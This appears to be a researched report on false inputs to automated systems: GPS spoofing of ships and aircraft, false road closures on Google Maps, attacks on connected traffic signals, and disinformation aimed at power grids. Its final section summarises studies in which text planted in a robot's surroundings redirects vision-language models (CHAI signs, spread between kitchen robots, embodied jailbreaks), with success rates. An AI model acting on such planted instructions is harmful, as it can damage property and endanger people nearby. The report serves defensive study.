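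Raymaker and colleagues call their results a lower bound, since the method ignores small displacements, short episodes and interference with a single ship. These exclusions include the most dangerous kind of deception. The method would have missed the deception of the *White Rose of Drachs*, both because the displacement was under 5 kilometres and because only one ship was affected. AIS data also include the position a receiver calculated but no information about the signal it used, so the study cannot locate a transmitter or identify its operator.

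Ships sometimes falsify their own positions too. The study attributes probable self-spoofing to between 16 and 215 vessels under sanctions, which hides their port calls from distant regulators. Any machine that uses AIS to avoid collisions must handle both accidental and deliberate position errors.

### The grounding of the *MSC Antonia*

On 10 May 2025 the *MSC Antonia*, a 304-metre container ship sailing from Sudan to Jeddah, ran aground near the Eliza Shoals in the Red Sea. No one was hurt, but the ship was stuck for more than five weeks. There is strong public evidence that the ship's receiver gave false positions, but weaker evidence that these caused the grounding. The accident has still become the standard example of a shipwreck caused by spoofing.

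The day before, a British service that relays warnings to merchant ships had announced several matching reports of interference in the Red Sea, according to Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*. The ship's broadcast position then jumped wildly, at one point to about 80 kilometres inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). Raymaker and colleagues report that the false track followed the same latitude as false tracks from other ships in January, matching to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre. The reported position of the bulk carrier *Charmous* had jumped onto such a line on 21 January, and those of at least 11 nearby ships did the same at overlapping times. This is hard to explain without a common source that was still operating, or operating again, in May.

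Two ship-tracking companies, Windward and Pole Star Global, inferred from AIS data that interference caused the accident. Those data cannot show what the officers saw on the bridge, which position they believed or what course they ordered. The operator, MSC, had not confirmed spoofing when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. The Georgia Tech study cites Shipwreck Log's *MSC Antonia* for the cause, but that entry describes the cause as under investigation and the owners as silent. No official findings appear to be public.

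Even the location of the accident was unclear at first. Riviera quoted a shipping consultant who used the ship's own broadcasts to place it 100 nautical miles south of Jeddah. The claims firm WK Webster (2025) placed it about 20 nautical miles northwest of the port.

Anna Raymaker, in an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026), describes a crew who saw their displayed position jump hundreds of miles south, became disoriented and ran aground. This is plausible, but unlike the slow deception of the yacht, such a large jump is conspicuous and cannot gradually lead a ship onto a shoal. If the account is right, the crew probably knew, or should have known, that the display was wrong, and failed to establish their real position by other means in time.

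Three weeks after the *MSC Antonia* grounding, on 31 May 2025, the bulk carrier *Meshka* ran aground in good visibility between Sweden and Denmark. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MESHKA* (2026) drew on crew interviews, a visit to the ship and the bridge's sound recordings, and traced the accident to poor voyage planning. The ship's electronic chart lacked the detailed coverage it needed, the bridge team overlooked buoys that were missing from the chart, and someone acknowledged a depth alarm without acting on it. Satellite interference played no part in the findings. Similar lapses could have contributed to the *MSC Antonia* grounding, with or without spoofing, but only a similar investigation could establish whether they did.

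### Interference off Long Beach

Interference also occurs far from any war. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach, California, radioed the local traffic service to report GPS outages. Haley and Goward (2026) collected evidence of the interference in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*. One container ship's broadcasts briefly implied a speed above 100 knots, and at least one other vessel's broadcasts stopped for nearly an hour. Aircraft and fixed monitoring stations recorded anomalies in the same hour, over an area more than 100 miles across. The weather was clear, and all the ships reached port safely.

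The likely cause was an American GPS test. The minutes of the local harbour safety committee mention a testing event, and Haley and Goward identify a scheduled test at the Point Mugu sea range as the best candidate, though they acknowledge that the data are inconclusive. The Coast Guard announces such tests in advance, but many mariners may not have known about this one.

Haley and Goward describe the jumps as consistent with spoofing, but that doesn't prove anyone sent counterfeit signals, because a receiver that is losing the real ones can also produce erratic positions. Either way, the ships' navigation systems displayed and broadcast false data in a busy shipping lane, apparently without anyone intending harm. The worst jumps lasted only a few minutes, so the Georgia Tech method, with its 30-minute window, would probably have missed them.

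### How often aircraft are affected

Published counts for aviation look contradictory because they measure different things. The airline association IATA's figure of 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024 covers events that airlines reported, 25,756 of them as jamming and 10,497 as spoofing. That is 0.77 events for every 1,000 flights. Jehad Faqir (2025) presented the figure at an ICAO regional meeting in Doha, in *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report*, and it is often wrongly attributed to ICAO.

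OPSGROUP, a membership organisation of pilots, dispatchers and airline staff, counted 41,000 flights that experienced spoofing between 15 July and 15 August 2024 (*Technical Guide GPS Spoofing*, 2024). That is almost four times the number of spoofing reports in IATA's 21 months of data. This suggests that many crews did not file a report, although the two datasets may not cover the same airlines or regions.

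IATA's recordings from aircraft systems contain 998,073 losses of GPS signal, or about 80 for every 1,000 flights. That is roughly a hundred times the rate at which crews report interference, but the gap doesn't measure how many attacks go unreported, because a receiver can lose its signal for harmless reasons and the two sources cover different sets of flights. The published rates imply about 12.5 million flights for the recordings and 47 million for the reports.

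The number of spoofed flights clearly rose during 2024, but the totals are less certain. OPSGROUP counted about 300 a day in January and about 1,500 a day in August. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, attributes a figure of more than 3,000 a day to the same workgroup, but that figure combines jamming and spoofing. The problem continued into 2025, when six European states reported almost 123,000 flights affected by radio interference, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025).

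Very little GPS spoofing appears to be aimed at airliners. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), produced by 950 participants, found no example of a direct, targeted attack on a civilian aircraft and attributed nearly all the spoofing to states involved in regional conflicts.

### What a false position or time disturbs on board

An airliner's satellite receiver supplies data to many systems besides the pilots' map. Faqir and OPSGROUP list effects ranging from wrong routes to wrong clocks.

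| System | What it takes from the receiver | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flight management system and map | Position | The map shifts, and the aircraft may leave its route |
| Ground proximity warning | Position, for comparison with a terrain database | Warnings of terrain that is not there |
| Position broadcasts (ADS-B) | Position | Controllers and nearby aircraft lose the position or receive a false one |
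| Satellite-based approaches | Position | The crew cannot fly them |
| Clock and data link | Time | The clock is wrong, and messages that depend on it may fail |

Pilots have reported several of these effects in flight. The Wall Street Journal (2024), citing OPSGROUP's anonymised records, reported that in September 2023 a false signal nearly led a private Embraer jet into Iranian airspace without clearance. In July 2024, the crew of an Airbus A320 leaving Cyprus described a severe map shift and the failure of a separate navigation system.

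The workgroup is most concerned about the ground proximity warning system, which helps stop crews from flying a working aircraft into a hillside. Crews are expected to react to its warnings at once. After spoofing, the system may not work properly even when genuine signals return. Airlines reported 8,896 events involving these warnings in the period IATA covered. Crews who hear false warnings on flight after flight learn to discount them, and may then ignore a real one.

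OPSGROUP considers it a significant possibility that a receiver will look normal after spoofing but still hold false data. A pilot or computer that trusts the position once it reappears could therefore be wrong.

### What an uncrewed ship or aircraft would have to go on

Nearly all these incidents involved human crews. They show that false positions get into working navigation systems through certified equipment and on a large scale, but not that anyone has manipulated an AI. In the closest example with an uncrewed machine, a demonstration, Humphreys's group deceived an $80,000 drone and made it plummet to the ground. The drone had no pilot on board to notice that the altitude was wrong.

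Crews have usually had other evidence of their position. Humphreys points out that experienced officers know their equipment is compromised when it shows them sailing in circles on land, and can then navigate with binoculars, radar and the shape of the coast. In a near-grounding on the Great Barrier Reef that gCaptain covered, a single faulty GPS unit gave every display on the bridge a wrong position, so agreement between the displays was no evidence that they were right. The pilot noticed the danger from a sector light, a shore light whose colour depends on the direction from which a ship sees it.

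An uncrewed ship could carry most of the same instruments. A camera can see a coloured light, and radar and a depth sounder can measure the distance to a coast or the seabed without satellites. Motion sensors can estimate a ship's movement for a while without an outside signal, though their errors grow with time. Software could compare these sources continuously, whereas people get distracted. ATSB's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* reports that the second mate in the reef incident had been given tasks that interfered with keeping a lookout. Software that slowed the ship at the first depth alarm might have done better than the bridge team of the *Meshka*.

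The harder problem is deciding which source to believe. In Fortune (2020), the German researcher Pérez Marcos warned that automation would leave machines to judge whether a GPS signal at sea is reliable and what to do next. A crew can improvise by calling the traffic service or asking the ship ahead, but a machine can do only what its designers provided for. If they let the satellite position correct the motion sensors or align the radar picture with the chart, a false position can introduce errors into the data that should reveal it.

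Human crews are a less dependable safeguard than this comparison suggests. In interviews that Raymaker describes for Georgia Tech, many mariners said they had no paper charts on board and little practice navigating by the stars. One said, "If you don't have charts and you're being spoofed, you're a little screwed." An uncrewed vessel with sensors that don't depend on satellites might be safer than such a ship, but one that relied on satellites alone would be less safe because nobody would be aboard to keep watch.

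Large ships need one to two nautical miles to stop or turn significantly, a distance that a ship at 12 knots covers in five to ten minutes. The open ocean has few landmarks to check a position against, but usually also little to hit. Near a coast, a machine has far more to check its position against, but may have only those few minutes to do so.

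## What happens when maps, traffic data, prices or news are false?

A false satellite signal affects only the receivers within range of a transmitter, but a false entry in an online map can reach every user of the service. More than two billion people use Google Maps each month, according to Google, which updates the map over 100 million times a day. If one of those updates wrongly marks a motorway as closed, thousands of drivers may get the same advice within minutes and turn off at the same exit.

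### Why a shared error does more harm than separate ones

Suppose a map service marks an open motorway as closed and diverts 2,000 vehicles an hour onto a country road that can carry 600. (The numbers are invented.) Each driver makes a sensible choice given the map, and a single car on the detour would lose only a few minutes. Together, the drivers form a queue that grows by 1,400 vehicles an hour. When *D* vehicles an hour arrive at a road with capacity *C*, and *D* is greater than *C*, the queue after *t* hours is:

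queue = (*D* − *C*) × *t*

If *D* is no greater than *C*, no lasting queue forms, so the harm depends heavily on how many of the 2,000 drivers follow the map.

| Share who follow the map | Vehicles an hour on the country road | Queue after two hours | Time to clear the queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | None | None |
| 30% | 600 | None | None |
| 50% | 1,000 | 800 vehicles | 1 hour 20 minutes |
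| 100% | 2,000 | 2,800 vehicles | 4 hours 40 minutes |

These figures assume that the country road has no other traffic and that nobody joins the queue after the service corrects the map. At seven metres per vehicle, the longest queue would be almost 20 kilometres long. A two-hour error would disrupt the road for nearly seven hours.

Separate mistakes rarely add up like this. If each of the 2,000 drivers had an independent 5% chance of wrongly believing that the motorway was closed, about 100 would leave it each hour, and almost never more than 130. The country road could easily carry them. If all the drivers instead relied on one service that was wrong in 5% of hours, the average would still be 100 diverted vehicles an hour, but all 2,000 would divert in those hours and none in the others. An engineer who tested one vehicle at a time would measure the same error rate in both cases.

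Human drivers soften the effect because some ignore the advice, some check another app and some know a better road. Vehicles that run the same software on the same map vary less in how they respond, so the effect of a false closure on an automated fleet could be close to that in the bottom row of the table.

A service that steers many vehicles can also reduce congestion. *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (Smith, 2026) reports that in a ten-city test, Google Maps sent some drivers on slower routes and congestion eased. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) simulated fleets of autonomous vehicles in Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco, and found that the effect of how often routes were reviewed varied between cities. Reviewing routes too often could make the fleet react before a stable sign of congestion had formed, while reviewing them too rarely left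 established bottlenecks in place.

### False road closures on Google Maps

On 29 May 2025, a public holiday that began a four-day break for many Germans, Google Maps wrongly showed large parts of the country's motorway network as closed. The error lasted around two hours according to Thubron (2025), in *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed*, or a few hours according to Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* (2025). Drivers left the motorways and jammed smaller roads. Brussels Signal's *If Germans invaded Belgium (again), would they use Google Maps?* (2025) describes gridlock on secondary roads in Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg, and traffic backed up into the Belgian and Dutch border regions. These accounts are journalists' descriptions rather than traffic measurements.

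Google said it had investigated "a technical issue" and removed the false closures, but did not explain the issue. GovTech's *Why did Google Maps falsely say most of the German autobahns* reports that "no one knows" why it happened. Google Maps combines reports from users with data from public authorities and other companies, so the error could have started in several places. Thubron notes that Apple Maps, Waze and the traffic reports all showed traffic moving freely, which suggests the fault lay inside Google Maps or in a source the others did not use. Some users suspected a terrorist attack or a state-sponsored hack, but none of these accounts establishes that anyone attacked the service.

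A smaller error near Wiesbaden lasted much longer. On 10 March 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the southbound A3 motorway as closed between Niedernhausen and the Wiesbaden interchange for more than half a day, according to the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*. Many drivers left the motorway to find another route, and the effect on the city's streets was worst during rush hour. Andreas Kowol, the head of the city's transport department, complained that Google took too long to correct the map and said such corrections must happen "within minutes, not hours". The city gave no cause and did not allege an attack.

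In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A9 in Scotland as closed. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reports that the app sent drivers onto a single-lane road through villages in Perthshire, and traffic in both directions overwhelmed it. Some drivers had to reverse to get out, and others sped past people's homes. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that residents of three villages could not leave home by car and that the disruption lasted a whole weekend. Google said it had fixed the problem, but users still reported trouble days later.

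An official source can also start such an error. In 2021 Google Maps and TomTom showed dozens of open roads in Oxford as closed, BBC News' *Oxford Low Traffic Neighbourhoods* (2021) reported. The county council said this happened after it submitted data about new traffic restrictions to a Google system. Verifying that the data came from the council would not have caught the error, and neither would comparing the two maps, because both were wrong.

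Some false closures may begin with a true report. Google Maps told drivers between Bolzano and Trento to leave Italy's A22 motorway although it was open, according to 9colonne's *Phantom closure on the Brenner highway*. The road's operator said maintenance work had narrowed the carriageway but not closed it. Software may have turned partial roadworks into a full closure, though this is a guess. Google Maps can also drop a road from its route options without showing a closure notice, as it did with part of the Dutch A2 in January 2022. The OECD's *Google Maps AI Glitch Removes Major Highway Segment* (2022) records that drivers ended up on slower local roads, that Google quickly fixed the error and that nobody reported any harm.

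Direct links between authorities and map services are becoming more common. By July 2026, more than 100 communities were sharing road closures through a programme run by the mapping company Esri, which can now pass them to Google Maps and Waze (Mitchell, *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze*). These links should help drivers learn of real closures sooner, but an error in a community's data could spread just as fast.

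Reports from drivers have a different safeguard: they expire. Google Maps asks other users to confirm a reported hazard and normally removes the report if nobody does. According to *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026), this removal process stopped working in some areas in October 2026, apparently including Chicago, and reports stayed on the map for hours or even days. Many of these reports were probably true when drivers made them. A machine that reads only the current map cannot tell an old report from a new one unless the service supplies the time of each report.

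An unreported closure can be more dangerous to a single vehicle than a false one. Thubron mentions a lawsuit against Google by the family of a North Carolina man who drove off a collapsed bridge while following the app's directions. A camera or lidar might detect a missing bridge just in time. These sensors would help less with a false closure, because the vehicle usually has to decide whether to exit long before it is close enough to check for the reported obstruction.

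### Ninety-nine phones in a cart

In the best-known deliberate deception of a traffic map, the Berlin performance artist Simon Weckert pulled a cart of 99 second-hand phones through the city's streets. deCourville dates the work, *Google Maps Hacks*, to February 2020. Traffic Technology Today's *Performance artist creates false Google Maps traffic jam alert* reports that Google Maps showed a traffic jam where the cart was and diverted drivers away from it, so Weckert walked along nearly empty streets.

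Map services estimate the speed of traffic from the movement of phones. Many phones moving slowly along a road usually mean many slow cars. The phones in the cart were on that street and moving at walking pace, so each could have reported its position accurately, but the map service wrongly inferred that they were in cars. A check for dozens of phones moving in a tight cluster might have prevented the error.

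The work shows that one person could create a false traffic jam on the map in 2020. It was not a controlled experiment, and it doesn't show how many drivers changed their route or whether the method would still work.

### False reports to traffic signals

Map errors usually affect the road only through a driver's actions, but some traffic signals act on vehicle data directly. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examined one such system, I-SIG, which was sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG chooses the order and length of the green phases at a junction based on the position and speed that vehicles broadcast by radio. In trials at real junctions in Arizona and California, it had reduced total delay by 26.6%.

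The researchers assumed that an attacker controlled the radio device in one vehicle near the junction and could falsify only that vehicle's movements. They also assumed that the government's certificate system worked, so every message came with valid proof of its sender. In simulations, the most effective false reports raised total delay by 68.1%. I-SIG normally cuts delay by 26.6%, so the attack makes delay about 23.4% higher than it would be without the system (0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234).

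The last vehicle due to arrive has a disproportionate influence on the plan, even among more than a hundred vehicles, because the developers limited how far ahead the software looks. In theory, the software plans far enough ahead to serve every approaching vehicle, but the roadside computer has only about five to seven seconds to finish each plan.

The system has a second weakness, which a faster computer would not remove. Until at least 95% of vehicles broadcast their movements, it cannot rely on those reports alone, so it uses them to estimate where the other vehicles are. A false report can distort that estimate and affect how the system treats vehicles that sent nothing. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching 95% would take 25 to 30 years.

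To make the simulation more realistic, the team filmed a real junction for an hour and counted the traffic by hand. In the simulated attack, cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lanes and blocked vehicles going straight. During the jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

The attack was designed to cause congestion, not collisions. Hardware at the junction enforces minimum and maximum green times whatever the planning software outputs, so the false reports could waste green time only within those limits. The researchers did not attack a working junction, and their results apply to the version of I-SIG they studied.

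Chen and colleagues recommend more robust planning software for the transition period, faster roadside computers, and sensors under the road authority's control that can expose false reports. Shen, Wan and colleagues later developed the sensor idea in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. A roadside sensor can show whether a vehicle is at its reported position.

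### False messages to drivers and households

False information can also disrupt infrastructure by persuading people to act together. In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021) showed 3,301 people a fake text message about a road accident and asked how likely they would be to change their route. On a scale from 0 to 10, 89% answered 6 or higher, but only 55% did so when asked about forwarding the message. Of another 1,000 people who saw a picture of a road-closure sign, 97% answered 6 or higher about changing their route.

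The researchers then simulated a day of traffic in Chicago with false alerts about ten locations. When the locations were spread across the city, the alerts diverted traffic onto streets well beyond those neighbourhoods. When all ten were in the business district, the effects reached up to 2 kilometres from the nearest location. Some streets inside the district became quieter, so an attacker could choose the area to disrupt but not exactly which streets would fill up.

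Waniek and colleagues also proved that choosing the most disruptive set of streets is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. This offers little protection, because the simulated attack caused widespread disruption with only a rough method.

False price offers can also overload an electricity grid, even if the attacker has no access to it. Raman, AlShebli and colleagues (2020), in *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid*, modelled fake messages that promise Londoners cheaper electricity in the evening. If enough people believe the offer and charge their electric cars then, they add to demand when it is already at its highest.

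Detailed data on London's network are not public, so the researchers built a model from street maps and the locations of nine large substations. They assumed that the network was heavily loaded and that a power line would shut down when:

(*P*attack − *P*normal) ÷ *P*normal > 10%

*P*normal is the usual peak demand on the line, and *P*attack is the peak after the messages. When a line shuts down, everything it supplies loses power.

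With electric cars in 20% of homes and 17% of people following the message, 35.4% of consumers lost power. That figure depends heavily on the assumed 10% margin. It fell to 5.9% with a 15% margin and to 1.4% with a 20% margin. Timely upgrades had an equally large effect. In the model, a grid not upgraded since 2020 could fail completely in 2025 if 5% of people followed the message. If the grid was already prepared for the electric cars expected by 2030, fewer than 20% of residents would lose power even if everyone followed the message.

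To estimate how many people would respond, the researchers surveyed 5,124 participants and simulated how the message might spread between friends. If the attacker first reached 30% of the population, between 9.4% and 26.8% of people followed the message, depending on the model. With electric cars in 15% of homes, this cut off power to between 5.6% and 100% of residents. Because this range is so wide, the study is more useful for identifying what the risk depends on than for predicting a blackout. The survey measured what people said they would do, and the model left out any response by the electricity companies, such as cutting off some customers to protect the rest. Raman and colleagues argue that extra generation would not help, because the power lines are overloaded, not the power stations.

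### Prices, weather and news without a person in between

Raman and colleagues note that their scenario does not apply to homes with automated energy management, which schedule appliances using price signals from the electricity company. A fake text message to the owner would not affect these homes. But a false price in the company's own signal might have a stronger effect on them than a fake text has on other homes, because no resident would have to read it, believe it and remember to act. If 50,000 homes each started a 7-kilowatt car charger when the price dropped, a single false price could add 350 megawatts of demand almost at once.

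A false weather forecast could also make thousands of buildings start heating early and at the same time, if their controllers all use that forecast to warm them before cold nights. A controller can check the current temperature with an outdoor thermometer, but not tomorrow's. Controllers would be less likely to act together if they used different forecasts or limited how far a forecast could change their heating.

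These price and weather scenarios are speculative. *Protecting infrastructure performance from disinformation attacks* also models an electricity network under disinformation, but neither it nor the study by Raman and colleagues documents a real grid or building controller that acted on a false price or forecast. Because both studies focus on modelling, the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no such incidents have happened.

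News affects physical machines less directly than a price or a road closure does. A controller can use a price as a number, but someone or something must first work out what a news story means for a particular machine. Language models can now do this. An AI agent that plans deliveries could search the web, find a false report of a flood and keep its robots away from a district. Schlichtkrull's tests, in which language models repeated misleading search results, make this plausible, but they involved no physical machines. None of the road incidents or infrastructure studies above includes a machine that moved because of a news story without a person's involvement.

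False news may also reach a machine indirectly, through a person who believes it. If a driver reads a false story about a flood and reports the road as closed, a delivery robot would receive an ordinary map entry, with no sign that it was based on the story.

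## Can text or speech in a robot's surroundings redirect it?

If a language model plans a robot's movements, a notice on a wall or a remark within earshot may change what the robot does. In experiments, planted text has sent a simulated drone to the wrong roof, made a model tell a small car to drive at an obstacle, and led simulated kitchen robots to break things. The evidence about products is much weaker and consists mainly of demonstrations that don't report success rates.

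### How a written sign becomes a command

An older sign classifier picks one label from a fixed list of, say, 40 traffic signs. Engineers decide in advance how the vehicle responds to each sign, so an attacker who fools the classifier can at worst trigger one of those 40 responses at the wrong moment. A handwritten notice about a side entrance is not on the list, so the classifier either ignores it or misclassifies it as one of the 40 signs.

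A vision-language model has no such list. Burbano and colleagues write its output as:

*y* = *f*ₗ(*f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*))

Here *I* is the camera image and *p* is the operator's written instruction. The functions *f*ᵥ and *f*ₜ convert the image and the instruction into numbers of the same kind, and the language model *f*ₗ uses both to write its answer *y*. Words in the image therefore affect the answer through the same calculation as the operator's words, so the model can confuse data with commands in images as it does in text.

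This openness also makes the models useful. A delivery robot can follow an unfamiliar notice about a side door, even though no programmer foresaw it. Burbano and colleagues mention online videos of autonomous vehicles struggling with flaggers, the people who direct traffic around roadworks. A vehicle that ignored all instructions from strangers would struggle too. It has to obey some strangers and not others, though their signs may look much the same.

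Burbano and colleagues identify the weak point as the short text plan that the model produces from what it perceives and passes to the vehicle's controller. A planted sign can change the decision without changing what the machine perceives, unlike a false lidar echo, which makes it detect something that is not there. In one test, GPT-4o's output described an obstacle ahead and a possible collision if the vehicle moved forward, but still gave the command to move forward, citing the sign as evidence that this was safe. A model's stated reasons aren't always the real cause of its answer, but the description of the scene was correct, so comparing it with another sensor would have revealed no error.

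### Misleading signs for drones and cars

In CHAI, an attack developed by Burbano and colleagues at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, the attacker can only show text to the camera. The researchers assume that the attacker knows the operator's standing instructions to the model and can test signs on the same model beforehand. This is reasonable for a machine built on a public model, but less so for one whose manufacturer keeps the model and its instructions private.

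The researchers chose three tasks. In the first, a drone making an emergency landing has to pick the safer of two roofs, and the attacker wants it to pick the crowded one. In the driving task, a research system called DriveLM answers a series of questions about six camera images and then chooses an action, such as braking for pedestrians. The third task uses CloudTrack, a program that helps a drone find and follow a particular object. CloudTrack has to find a police car, and the attacker wants it to select an ordinary car.

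Burbano and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 95.5% for tracking, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for landing. The 95.5% appears only in their introduction, and the highest rate in their detailed tracking results is 92.5%. UC Santa Cruz's own account, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives a lower figure of 68.1% for landing.

The researchers measured those rates on images they had also used to develop the signs. They then tested the same signs on held-back images. That test is a better guide to what an attacker could expect in a new scene.

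| Task | Model | Attacker's target answer with no sign | With a misleading sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |

GPT-4o was almost as easy to mislead in new scenes as in familiar ones. InternVL, an open model that can run on a machine's own hardware, was harder to mislead but made more mistakes when no sign was present. In the driving task, the sign raised its error rate by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, robots will become easier to misdirect as models get better at reading, unless developers also teach models when to disregard what they read. But two models are too few to establish that, and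 newer models have replaced both.

Plain signs often failed. In two of the examples, a person held up a simple sign urging the vehicle on, and DriveLM still stopped for the pedestrians. In the landing images, plain signs misled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the finished signs. In the tracking task, however, plain signs worked 86.5% of the time. UC Santa Cruz reports that the researchers don't fully understand why a sign's appearance can determine whether it works. A sign scrawled without preparation would probably work less often than the headline rates suggest, but how much less depends on the task.

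The tracking task may have been easier because it involves a false fact more than a command. Writing on a car is normally good evidence of whose car it is, and the model would need to check it against other evidence, such as the number plate or the car's reported position.

The older kind of camera attack, which uses an adversarial pattern, was much less effective. In a digital test on another open model, a pattern covering 5.5% of the landing image raised the rate of wrong choices from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to only 40%. A vision-language model may resist patterns that fool a classifier but still follow written instructions, which a classifier cannot read.

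### From single images to a moving machine

Most of these results come from separate images, but a moving machine keeps taking new ones and could correct an early mistake. Burbano and colleagues tested this in a flight simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but with a sign it went to a roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs, even though the height, viewing angle and lighting changed as it descended. The new images did not correct the error, presumably because the sign was still in view.

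Simulated rain gave only limited protection. It lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 91% to 80% in the tracking task, but left it at about 72% in the landing task. The signs also worked in Chinese and Spanish in driving examples, so a filter that checked only for English commands would miss some of them.

The team also tested planted signs on a small robotic car in a university corridor. Another robotic vehicle blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o generated the command to proceed 4.3% of the time without a planted sign, but 87.8% of the time with a printed sign in one arrangement and 92.5% in another. InternVL did so 17.4% of the time without a sign, and 54.3% and 42.1% of the time in the same two arrangements.

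Burbano and colleagues define a success in this test as the car moving forward and colliding, but they describe evaluating it on photographs taken in different positions and lighting. The percentages are therefore probably rates of wrong commands, not crashes. The test does show that a printed sign still works when captured through a real lens in poor light, conditions in which many digital attacks fail.

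### Text that spreads from one robot to another

If one language model plans for a team of robots, text that one robot reads may affect the others. *When Prompts Control Robots* examined this in a simulated household kitchen, where GPT-4o-mini planned for one, two or three robots with ordinary jobs, such as putting food in the fridge. The planted text was meant to make them break two objects or carry out a four-step sequence that would be dangerous in a real kitchen.

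The simulated robots had no software for reading signs. The researchers inserted the text directly into the list of things a robot had observed, and they call their attack success rates an upper bound because a real camera would sometimes misread the words. The rate is the share of the attacker's steps that the robots completed, so a robot that broke one of the two objects scored 50%. The researchers ran each attack condition only five times.

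A bare order planted in a single robot's observations scored 20%, while the most effective texts scored 70%. Plain signs similarly failed in the driving examples. Longer sequences were harder to bring about. Across three of the texts, the average score fell from 63% for breaking two objects to 15% for the four-step sequence. The researchers suggest that the system's overall planner never saw the planted text and so kept returning the robot to its real job. In a later test, however, the planner did pick up harmful steps from a robot's observations, so this explanation is uncertain.

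Some of the damage was permanent. In one task, the robot had to put away a mug that the attacker wanted broken. The attacker's text was planted in the robot's observations in some runs and added to the task itself in others. In 19 of the 20 runs, the robot broke the mug before putting it away. It often resumed the task afterwards but could no longer complete it.

With two robots, text in the first robot's observations led the second to carry out harmful actions in all five runs, even though the second robot's observations were clean. The text could spread because the model received both robots' observations in one request and returned both robots' actions in one answer. Text in the second robot's observations never affected the first. With three robots, the text spread from the first to each of the others in 60% of runs, but never from the last to either of the others.

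The researchers attribute this one-way spread to the order of the prompt, saying the model had already chosen the first robot's action by the time it reached the text about the second. That can't be quite right, because a language model receives the whole prompt before it writes any of its answer. The model may instead have tended to give harmful actions to the robot listed second, which averaged 7.2 of them when both robots had the planted text, compared with 2.4 for the first. The order seems to matter in either case, but five runs per condition in one kitchen can't establish a general rule.

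In 13 of the 30 attacked team runs, the robots completed both the attacker's goal and their own task, so a supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have missed the harm.

### Does a separate model call for each robot help?

*When Prompts Control Robots* also tested a design in which each robot's actions come from a separate model call containing only that robot's observations. The researchers first repeated the two-robot test with a shared call, and the text spread in 60% of runs, compared with 100% before. With separate calls, it did not spread in any run.

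The difference between three cases in five and none in five could be luck. If separate calls had no effect, all three cases would still fall in the shared-call group about 8% of the time. Adding the five earlier runs gives eight cases in ten against none in five, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Separate calls therefore very probably reduce the spread.

Separate calls do not protect a robot whose own observations contain the text. That robot still obeyed it, and its average number of harmful actions rose from 0.8 to 4.4 because the model no longer passed the work to the robot's teammate. The team's overall attack success rate fell from 90% to 50%. When both robots' observations contained the text, the second robot acted on it in every run, with or without separate calls.

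The robots still shared a memory and an overall plan. In three of the five runs with separate calls, the shared plan gave the clean robot harmful steps, but the robot kept to the owner's task. The researchers then tried 12 adapted texts. Eleven, each tried once, led to no harmful action by the clean robot. The twelfth led to harmful action in one of five runs. In four of those five runs, the clean robot adopted the false story in its written reasoning, though most of its actions remained correct. A monitor that watched only movements would not have detected this until the robot acted on it.

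### Jailbreaks on walls and false descriptions of rooms

Planted text can also jailbreak a model, which means making it do something its safety training should lead it to refuse. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text in a robot's surroundings could do this even when no user had asked the robot for anything harmful. The tests used 3,957 combinations of task and scene and six vision-language models, all in simulation.

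The attack succeeded 75% of the time against Qwen3-VL, an open Chinese model, and 59% of the time against GPT-4o. When the attack aimed to stop the models from planning legitimate tasks, their planning success fell by 76.7% and 56.6% respectively. Existing defences helped only partly, and the attack still succeeded 52% of the time against one and 65% against another. These tests cover far more scenes than the kitchen experiments or CHAI, which used just over a hundred images, so the weakness is unlikely to come from a few unusual images. They provide less evidence about how a real robot would move.

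Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, planted false facts rather than commands. Many robots convert what they sense into a written description of the room before a language model plans anything. The description lists objects and their properties, where things are, what the robot can do with them and whether its last action worked. The researchers altered a few of these entries and left the user's instruction unchanged. If a cup is on the table but the description places it on a shelf, a sound plan will send the robot to the shelf.

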